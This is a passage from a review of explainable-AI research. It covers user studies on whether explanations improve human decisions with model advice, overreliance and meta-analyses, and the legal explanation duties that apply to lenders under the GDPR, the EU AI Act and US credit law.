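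Small samples are a problem even for careful researchers. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, based on an estimate of how much scores would vary. Scores varied more than that in the group with fully correct heatmaps, which is partly why the comparison between 85% and 100% remained unclear. Small samples also make it easy to conclude wrongly that two explanations are equally good. Shymanski and colleagues predicted that users' satisfaction ratings for placebos and useful explanations would not differ significantly, but a study can get that result simply by having too few participants to detect a difference. Baer and colleagues used a better procedure, deciding beforehand that two extra errors in 20 predictions would be a meaningful loss and then testing whether they could rule out a loss that large.

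Lay participants are easier to recruit, but their reactions may not match those of experienced users. Stefanowski reports that in the survey of animal photographs, people who had used explanation methods before showed a stronger preference for ProtoPNet, while newcomers preferred a rival method. A small pilot study revealed that respondents were confused because each method drew its heatmaps in a different style, so the survey's designer converted them all to a common format. This made the comparison of content fairer, but Colin and colleagues would object that a confusing format is part of what makes an explanation bad. Researchers can address both concerns by testing the original and standardised versions on separate groups.

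Whether an explanation helps also depends on how hard the task is. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people without training learned to classify four types of breast cancer cells. The researchers had expected the task to be hard enough for explanations to help, but after a short learning period people did almost as well as the neural network, which left little for an explanation to improve. Even a correct explanation may not help if the task is too hard, as the one with curves was for many participants.

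Pičulin and colleagues call for higher methodological standards, more appreciation of good user studies within the AI community, and less reliance on evaluation without people. Higher standards are feasible. Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and then published the data. Studies with lay participants need not be expensive either, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Doctors and pilots are much harder to recruit, and researchers have little reason to make the effort if conferences mostly reward new methods.

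It is harder to judge whether researchers should rely less on tests without people. The experiments support the complaint that a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the model. But a user study can't replace a faithfulness test. Suppose a heatmap for the wolf classifier wrongly highlighted the sky instead of the snow. If the sky was also paler in the snowy photographs, people might learn to predict the classifier's output well from the sky, and only an experiment on the classifier itself would reveal the mistake.

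## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

People can use a model's advice well without understanding the whole model, as long as they know when to follow the advice and when to overrule it. Explanations could help by exposing bad advice. For example, if the heatmap for the label "horse" highlights a copyright tag, people have good reason to doubt the label. In most experiments, though, people who received advice with explanations did only slightly better, if at all, than people who received the advice alone. The clearest exception is an experiment in a factory, where heatmaps made workers much better at finding faulty circuit boards.

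### What counts as an improvement

A complete experiment compares the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's advice, and the person with both the advice and an explanation. If a study has no group with unexplained advice, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from the advice or the explanation. If it doesn't report the model's own score, readers may see a good result for the person and model together and not realize that the model would have done better alone.

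In an invented example, a model advises a bank employee on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and its advice is right 800 times. Whenever she rejects wrong advice, she gets the right answer, because there are only two options. Explanations raise the share of right advice she accepts from 85% to 92%, but they lower the share of wrong advice she rejects from 50% to 25%.

| Who decides | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
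|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 800 |
| Employee with advice | 680 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 780 |
| Employee with advice and explanations | 736 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 786 |

With explanations, she rejects good advice 56 fewer times but also misses 50 more mistakes. The net gain is six correct decisions in 1,000, and she still does worse than the model alone. She now accepts 75% of the model's wrong advice, up from 50% without explanations. Researchers call accepting a model's wrong output overreliance.

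If the model is right with probability $p$, and a person accepts a share $a$ of its right advice and rejects a share $r$ of its wrong advice, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r.$$

When $p$ is 0.8, a one-point gain in $a$ offsets a four-point loss in $r$. Explanations that make people more trusting therefore look better when the model is more accurate. If the model gave right advice only 700 times and the employee behaved as before, explanations would lower her accuracy from 74.5% to 71.9%.

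### Tests against a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that many earlier studies compared explained advice with no advice, and used models far more accurate than the people they advised. In one study, people working alone classified reviews as deceptive or genuine with 51.1% accuracy. With a model that explained its advice, they reached 74.6%, but the model alone reached 87.0%. In all eight earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, the model performed better alone than with a person.

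They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group. The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 logic questions.

One group worked without the model. The others saw the model's answer and a confidence score, its estimate of the chance that the answer was right, and some also saw explanations. For reviews, LIME or one of the researchers chose which words or phrases to highlight. For logic questions, a researcher wrote short arguments. People judging reviews earned a small bonus for each correct answer and an extra one for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by always accepting the model's answer.

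On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the confidence score, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the model's answer. The people and the model did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations produced no significant improvement over the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

As in the invented example, the overall averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer tended to help people when the model was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes about books were obvious, so people learned to rely on the model less. The results for wrong answers come from only eight reviews in each set and seven logic questions, so they may partly reflect the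 choice of items. The finding that explanations brought no overall gain doesn't have this weakness.

People nevertheless liked the best explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw phrases picked by a researcher called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, so a developer relying on user feedback would have kept the explanations.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses the review tasks and offers a reason for the result. It estimates that the explanations contained very little useful information that people weren't already using. This makes sense, because anyone who can read a review can see its positive and negative words. The paper also reanalyses a study in which people had to detect deceptive text, where all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. Signs of deception are harder to notice, so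 a highlight may have told people something new.

### An experiment with eight conditions

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2023) compared a wider range of explanations. Their 286 participants read short paragraphs and answered multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual agent. One group got no explanation, and each other group got one of seven kinds, including a counterfactual, a decision tree, similar past cases, scores for each feature, and the probability of each answer. People rated counterfactuals, past cases and sentences naming the most relevant feature as more explainable than probability scores. However, explanations did not change how often people followed the agent's suggestions.

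Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, cites this experiment as evidence that explanation methods still need much improvement. He reports that scores for the best method, counterfactuals, and the worst, probability scores, differed by only 20%, and concludes that complex methods bring limited benefits. The experiment gives only limited support for these claims. Silva and colleagues produced the explanations themselves to make sure that they were relevant and of high quality, so the results show what people do with good explanations but provide little evidence about LIME or SHAP. Each of the eight groups also had only about 36 people.

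Silva and colleagues also found that people who rated the agent as more explainable answered more questions correctly. The researchers say that they did not investigate cause and effect. Clear explanations could have improved decisions, or people who did well may have felt more generous towards the agent, since they saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, before filling in the final questionnaire.

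### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which helps when each one is small. To put different tasks on a common scale, it divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores. The result, written $g$, is 0.1 if one group averages one percentage point higher than the other and the standard deviation is ten points.

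*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person ($g=-0.54$), but beat both when the person was better than the AI ($g=0.46$).

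One of the experiments they describe used the same design for several tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate on each of these two:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the model is wrong. People who are bad at detecting fake reviews, for example, have little basis for deciding whether to believe the model.

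Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work. But this part of their analysis compares experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants, which could have hidden a small effect.

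*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing groups within the same experiment. The meta-analysis covers 33 studies of classification tasks, with 7,706 participants in the comparison between explained advice and advice alone. Adding explanations improved performance by $g=0.09$ (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Explained advice beat no advice by $g=0.52$, so the advice itself probably accounts for most of the benefit.

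Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that faults in its design or reporting distorted the result, and found larger benefits in the studies at higher risk.

| Studies included | Effect of adding explanations to advice ($g$) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| All except those at high risk | 0.07 |

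After he removed the high-risk studies, the effect was no longer statistically significant, although a small benefit is still more likely than none. The type of explanation made little difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences were well within the range of chance. Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine papers, published in 2022, also found a small effect that wasn't significant.

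Explanations may still help or harm considerably on some tasks despite this small average, because Haag found that most of the variation between results came from a few unusual groups. His comparison also groups advice alone with advice that includes a confidence score, so it can't show whether explanations help more than a good confidence score.

Explanations may help more when the AI is generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 420 papers on generative AI and found larger improvements over people working alone in experiments where the AI explained itself than in those where it didn't. The paper describes this finding as exploratory, and the comparison with unaided people doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

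### Factory workers and radiologists

Most of these experiments used online volunteers and simplified tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested experts on their own kind of work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, under a realistic time limit. They all saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers in the control condition had only these aids, while those in the other condition also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

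In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. Again, everyone saw the model's score, but only some also saw a heatmap. The table gives the averages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty boards and the share of sound boards that workers identified correctly. For X-rays, the two shares are of images with lesions and images without.

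| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory study, heatmaps helped workers accept right advice and reject wrong advice without slowing them down. With heatmaps, 73.1% of workers beat the model's own balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and used random assignment, so there is little reason to think the gain was a fluke.

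The X-ray result is more like that of the invented bank employee. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, and they did better overall because the model was usually right. To separate these effects, we can subtract the share of wrong advice that people accept from the share of right advice they accept. In the factory, this difference rose from 80 to 96 points, so the heatmaps helped workers tell good advice from bad. Among radiologists, it rose only from 30 to 33 points. For the bank employee, it fell from 35 to 17 points even though her accuracy went up slightly.

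Judging by its scores, the model was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so the figures for cases where its advice was wrong could change a lot with different images.

The comparison with the model also depends on the measure. Radiologists with heatmaps had a slightly higher balanced accuracy than the model's 82.2%, mainly because they found 90.4% of the lesions and the model found 71.4%, but they also raised many more false alarms. If every X-ray counts equally, the published averages imply that the model was right on 90% of them and the radiologists on about 79% with heatmaps and 71% without. Balanced accuracy gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much total weight as the 43 without, which is reasonable if missing a lesion is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

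### Why the factory result differs

Heatmaps helped even people without expertise in the factory task, so expertise probably doesn't explain most of the difference from the review tasks. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The workers' expertise may have added a little, because an expert can compare an explanation with what she knows.

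The difference in tasks accounts for the results better. A heatmap shows a worker where to look on a crowded circuit board, and she can compare that spot with the photograph of a faultless board to see whether a component is missing. She doesn't have to know how the model works or even whether the heatmap is faithful to it. A highlighted word in a beer review helps the reader much less, because the word may be positive while the review as a whole is negative. Bansal and colleagues show one review that begins with praise and ends with criticism, and point out that a reader might stop at the highlighted first sentence.

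There was also more room for improvement in the factory. Workers without heatmaps scored seven points below the model, so they could gain a lot just by trusting it more. On the beer reviews, people with only a confidence score already scored five points above the model. To improve further, they had to get better at spotting its mistakes, and the explanations didn't help with that.

The type of explanation may matter within a given task, even though Haag found no overall difference. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues. When the model was confident but wrong, people overrelied on it more often if it showed them similar examples than if it gave them features or rules. The same paper reports a different experiment in which feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance,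 so a developer can't choose a type just by looking up which is best.

### The white-box paradox

An explanation that looks bad can make a person reject correct advice, and one that looks persuasive can make them accept wrong advice. Some researchers call this the white-box paradox, because making a model transparent was supposed to prevent both mistakes.

Faithful explanations can lead people to reject correct predictions or accept wrong ones. In the blood-pressure example from earlier, a doctor who sees age at the top of the explanation might reject a correct prediction because she knows that age has nothing to do with the disease. If an X-ray model mistakes a harmless scar for a lesion, a faithful heatmap will highlight the scar. The radiologist will see a suspicious spot there too, and may accept the wrong prediction.

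Experiments have produced both kinds of harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for 60 participants to judge how well a system performed. The opposite harm occurred with the beer reviews, where explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice. Bad explanations may also affect what people learn. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, summarises a 2025 study by Spitzer and colleagues. The study found that incorrect explanations harmed people's reasoning and their knowledge of how to do the task, as well as their performance with the AI.

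The paradox disappears if explanations of right advice look more convincing than explanations of wrong advice. When workers inspect circuit boards, they often do, because the worker can see whether the highlighted part is damaged. In loan decisions they may not, because "low income" and "high debt" sound like good reasons for a refusal whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Making an explanation clearer or more pleasant to read doesn't fix this, and the experiments with placebo explanations suggest that it may make people more satisfied with bad advice.

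### Tests with doctors

This problem is likely to arise in medicine, because doctors often have to approve or reject a model's diagnosis. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Some of the advice came from an ordinary model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and heatmaps that could have revealed the bias didn't significantly reduce this effect. The ordinary model's advice improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more when it came with explanations. Senoner and colleagues quote the same figure for an earlier experiment with biased explanations, and suggest that seeing those explanations may have lowered participants' trust and made the benefit smaller.

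That objection is fair if the question is how much good explanations can help. But Jabbour and colleagues tested the situation where hospitals most need explanations to work, because a doctor who already knows a model is sound has less use for an explanation.

A newer experiment had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, built a model that explains its diagnoses with the features dermatologists use, in words and as marked regions of the image. They asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation.

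The improvement was statistically significant but small, at roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. While 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse. As in the experiment with wolves and huskies, everyone saw the images first without explanations and then again with them, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. Eye-tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the model, which suggests they were thinking harder about those cases.

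Reviews from 2026 show that the clinical evidence is mixed and thin. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened performance in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, but it is consistent with Haag's estimate that the average benefit is slight.

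*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of models for scans that staff take at the bedside or in a clinic. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, and only two gave them to clinical users. No study tested whether users understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

### Ways to reduce overreliance

One way to reduce overreliance on a model is to make people give their own answer before they see the model's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose designs by user ratings might reject the most effective ones.

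People who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may also reject more good advice, so reducing overreliance doesn't by itself make the remedy worthwhile. Suppose that answering first makes the bank employee reject 45% of the wrong advice instead of 25%. She then avoids 40 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. But if she also accepts only 87% of the right advice instead of 92%, she makes 40 new ones. A study of this remedy therefore has to report both rates.

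Another way to reduce overreliance is to make a model's answers easier to check. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking a model against what they stand to gain. In their experiments, people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer to a hard maze much easier to check.

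This would account for much of the difference between circuit boards and reviews. It also fits *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study in which participants often spent little time on the explanations. Some overreliance may be sensible. If a wrong decision costs the bank £1,000 and the model is wrong 20% of the time, a check that always finds the mistake is worth up to £200. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the same check is worth only up to £10. As models improve, people have less reason to check each piece of advice, even though the remaining mistakes may be serious.

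Some advice is hard to check even with an explanation. A heatmap can point a radiologist to a suspected lesion, but if the model classifies an X-ray as clear, she still has to search the whole image to be sure. This may be why heatmaps didn't help radiologists find more lesions in the study by Senoner and colleagues, though those radiologists were also cautious to begin with.

A third approach is to show evidence for more than one answer. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting both the evidence that a review was positive and the evidence that it was negative. In a pilot study, this reduced both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice. In the main study, it was no better or worse overall than explaining the model's answer alone. They then tried an adaptive version, which explained only the model's answer when the model was confident and both answers when it wasn't. As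 the researchers had hoped, people agreed with the model less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy still didn't improve significantly. Doubting the model helps only if people can then work out the right answer themselves, and the model can also be wrong when its confidence is high.

The adaptive version suggests a simpler option, withholding explanations whenever the model's confidence is low. Suppose the bank's model has high confidence in 600 of the 1,000 decisions and gets 570 of them right, and has low confidence in the other 400 and gets 230 right. The employee sees explanations only for the high-confidence advice. If she otherwise behaves as before, she gets about 532 of the first group right and 280 of the second. Her total of 812 is better than always showing explanations (786), never showing them (780), or leaving every decision to the model (800). The gain depends on her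 treating high- and low-confidence advice alike apart from the explanations, and on the model's confidence scores indicating when it is likely to be wrong. The neural network that Bansal and colleagues used gave poor confidence scores until they corrected them with extra data.

Developers can also leave explanations out if they add nothing to a confidence score. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests a way to check this before building elaborate explanations. Researchers would first watch people decide without explanations, work out what information they fail to use, and then choose explanations that supply it. For the beer reviews, such a test might have shown that explanations could add little useful information.

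Vaccaro and colleagues propose the larger change of giving the model only the parts of a task that it does better than people and leaving the rest to a person. That person would then have less advice to accept or reject, and so fewer chances to rely on the model too much. Only three of the 106 experiments in their 2024 analysis divided the work in advance. In those three, the combination did better on average than the person or the AI alone ($g=0.22$), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the idea works.

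## Can explanations serve everyone who needs one, and satisfy the law?

A bank may still have to explain a lending decision to other people, however it divides the work between its model and its staff. An applicant wants to know why she didn't get a loan, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank treats applicants fairly. They need different explanations, and may need information the bank would rather keep private. European and US law require explanations of certain decisions, but a lender can often give whichever of several correct explanations suits it best.

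### One refusal and five stakeholders

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 0.05 points for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 0.5 if she lives in a particular district, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. Most people in the district belong to an ethnic minority, so the deduction may be unlawful discrimination. An applicant who lives there and earns £25,000 scores 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, and the bank refuses her. She would have got the loan if she had earned £30,000 or lived outside the district.

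The table takes the five groups of stakeholders that Meske and colleagues identify and shows what each might need to know about this refusal.

| Stakeholder | What they need to know | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model has a fault, and where | Attributions for many applicants, followed by tests on altered applications |
| Regulator | Whether the model complies with the law | Approval rates for different groups, and scores for applications that differ only in district |
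| Manager | Whether the model and the staff follow the bank's rules | A global explanation, and a record of how often staff overrule the model |
| User (the loan officer) | Whether to accept this recommendation | The main factors in this case, to compare with her own reasoning |
| Person affected (the applicant) | Whether the decision was fair, and what she can do about it | Reasons that she can understand and challenge |

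Some of these differences are only about detail and language, and the bank can deal with them by writing several explanations. Longo and colleagues point out that even within the same company, a business person mostly wants to know how the system affects profits, while a technical person wants to know whether it works as intended.

Other differences are conflicts of interest. A regulator wants to find the deduction for the district, but a manager who fears a lawsuit may not want the applicant to learn about it. An explanation that shows similar past applications might help the loan officer, but sending it to the applicant would reveal other customers' details. The bank may also have a legitimate concern that applicants who know about the deduction will give a relative's address, but it could use that concern as an excuse to keep an unlawful rule secret.

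The explanation the applicant wants also depends on how people normally explain things to each other. Drawing on the social sciences, Miller (2019) found in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that people want explanations that are contrastive, selective and social. A contrastive explanation shows why one thing happened rather than another. If the applicant asks why a neighbour who earns £35,000 got a loan and she didn't, the answer is her income. If she asks why a colleague on her own salary got one, the answer is her district. A selective explanation gives one or two causes instead of all of them. A social explanation is part of a conversation, in which the explainer considers what the listener already knows and the listener can ask more.

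A letter that contains a counterfactual is contrastive and selective, but the applicant can't ask it follow-up questions. The bank also chooses the contrast for her. If it writes that she would have got the loan with an income of £30,000, it has answered the question about the neighbour but not the one about the colleague.

### Who gets explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of how organisations use explanations, found that few explanations reached the people affected by the models' predictions. The researchers interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations, and roughly 30 of the interviewees described how their organisations used explanations of individual predictions. The most common audience was engineers, who used the explanations to check a model before release. The most common type was feature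 attribution, usually with Shapley values.

In five of the researchers' eight examples of these uses, the explanations went to engineers. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. One of the five was a healthcare project about access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. It gave engineers counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for people affected by a decision.

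Organisations had practical reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Some explanations took too long to compute, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations could help outsiders reconstruct private training data. Explanations also often contradicted experts' beliefs, partly because models had learned correlations with no causal basis. Engineers found these contradictions useful for debugging. An explanation that exposes such a correlation could also give a refused applicant grounds for a complaint, so she has the most to lose if the organisation neither shares it nor fixes the model.

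These interviews are at least seven years old. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may not have been typical. More recent evidence is indirect and doesn't show whether practice has changed, because neither the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues nor the review of bedside and clinic imaging measured how often explanations reach loan applicants or patients.

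The stakeholders also seem to have had little contact with each other. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues held a one-day meeting of academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers to develop a shared language, because little earlier work had tried to get such groups talking about explanations (*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, 2020).

### Does personalisation help?

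A developer and an applicant need different explanations because they have different tasks. Personalisation goes further and adapts the explanation to an individual's traits, such as age, experience or personality. Meske and colleagues recommend it, citing a 2011 study by Li and Gregor in which personalised explanations could improve users' opinions of the explanations and of the system's usefulness. *How to explain AI systems to end users* (Laato, Tiainen and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 studies and also recommends personalised explanations, which should be available on request.

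Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, tested whether such traits matter. They asked 149 people recruited online to imagine working for a social media company whose AI system flagged toxic comments. For 20 minutes, participants reviewed comments that a real classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words that contributed most to each label, and participants could correct the label or change a word's weight. They then answered 12 questions, worth a total of 15 points, about how the system worked.

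The researchers tested whether eight traits (age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits) predicted four outcomes (engagement, trust, how well people thought they understood the system, and their scores on the questions). The traits predicted very little. Older people understood the system slightly less well, scoring about 1.1 points lower than people 20 years younger. People higher in openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas, also did slightly worse. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

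The result for openness is weak evidence, because it is one of 32 possible relationships between a trait and an outcome and could easily be due to chance. The study also measured each personality trait with only two questions, which is less reliable for openness than for the other traits. The result for age is stronger, but the study provides less evidence about experience, because most participants had little experience with AI.

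Nimmo and colleagues conclude that researchers should question whether to pursue personalisation based on such fine-grained traits. Their results support some scepticism, but everyone in the study saw the same kind of explanation, so it didn't test personalisation itself. Two groups might understand word highlights equally well, yet one might do better with examples and the other with a written rule. A direct test would give some people an explanation chosen to suit their traits and others one chosen at random, then compare how well each group understood the model.

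Such a test would have to measure understanding by asking people questions about the model, because their ratings of their own understanding were again almost uncorrelated with their scores (a correlation of 0.014). Personalisation also requires data about the user, and a bank would need better evidence than this to justify collecting personality profiles for its refusal letters.

### What the law requires

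The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if it needs to for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In these cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

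For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions such a right only in a recital, an introductory passage without the same legal force as the articles. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) wrote that the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately have to settle the question.

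On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it used so that she can understand which of her personal data went into the decision, as summarised in MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

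The credit scoring agency doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. But it can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It has to inform a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain clearly the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 appears to reach further than the GDPR's restriction, which covers only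 decisions made solely by automated means. It could also apply when a loan officer makes the decision with the model's advice.

It is less clear when applicants can start to use this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main duties for them. For credit scoring and similar uses, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

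Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. On a literal reading, its right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply yet, so a bank could argue that it doesn't have to give anyone this explanation before December 2027.

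In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders who refuse credit to give their reasons in an adverse-action notice. Longo and colleagues write that banks must provide adverse-action codes, which stand for the reasons, and a clear explanation. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself, so it would remain even if regulators changed or withdrew their guidance on AI.

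### Which explanations could meet these duties?

None of these laws requires a particular explanation method. The table suggests what a bank could offer under each and what a typical explanation would leave out.

| Duty | What could help to meet it | What it might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain the procedure and principles so that the person can challenge the decision | A plain description of how the score works, with a counterfactual for this applicant | A counterfactual alone doesn't describe the procedure |
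| AI Act: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The main factors in the score, and an account of how the loan officer used it | SHAP and LIME explain the score, not what the officer did with it |
| US law: give the reasons for refusing credit | A ranked list of the features that lowered the score | The ranking can depend on the baseline |

The bank can easily meet these duties for the model in the example, because it can describe the whole rule in a sentence. This is much harder for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The bank could instead describe a global surrogate, such as a short decision tree, but if the tree sometimes disagrees with the network, it isn't clear that the bank has described the procedure it used. A court would then have to decide how accurate a simplified account must be, and faithfulness is hard to measure.

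The Austrian case also shows why explaining a score may not be enough. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, the customer's credit score was good. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of that score wouldn't have told her why she couldn't get a €10 phone contract. She needed to know how the score, or something else, had led to the refusal.

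### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues object more fundamentally to using post-hoc explanations to meet legal duties. They distinguish cooperative situations, where everyone has the same goal, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it all want it to work, so they have good reason to look for the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused an applicant knows that she may use its explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give one she can't contest.

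The bank doesn't need to lie. Suppose it explains the score of 0.75 with SHAP. For a linear model like this one, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average in a reference group. Suppose also that the average income is £30,000 both in her district and among all applicants, and that 20% of applicants live in the district.

| Reference group | Effect of her income | Effect of her district |
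|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| Applicants from her district | −0.25 | 0 |

If the bank compares her with all applicants, her district is the main reason for her low score. If it compares her with her neighbours, the district disappears from the explanation because they all get the same deduction. Both calculations are correct, and anyone who repeats them will get the same numbers. The bank can send her the second explanation and write that her income was too low.

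Bordt and colleagues show that a company can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the model itself. On German Credit, the loan dataset from earlier sections, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even in those cases. A company with several equally accurate models could therefore deploy the one whose explanations look best.

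An outsider would struggle to detect any of this from the explanations. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, which contain no real pattern to learn.

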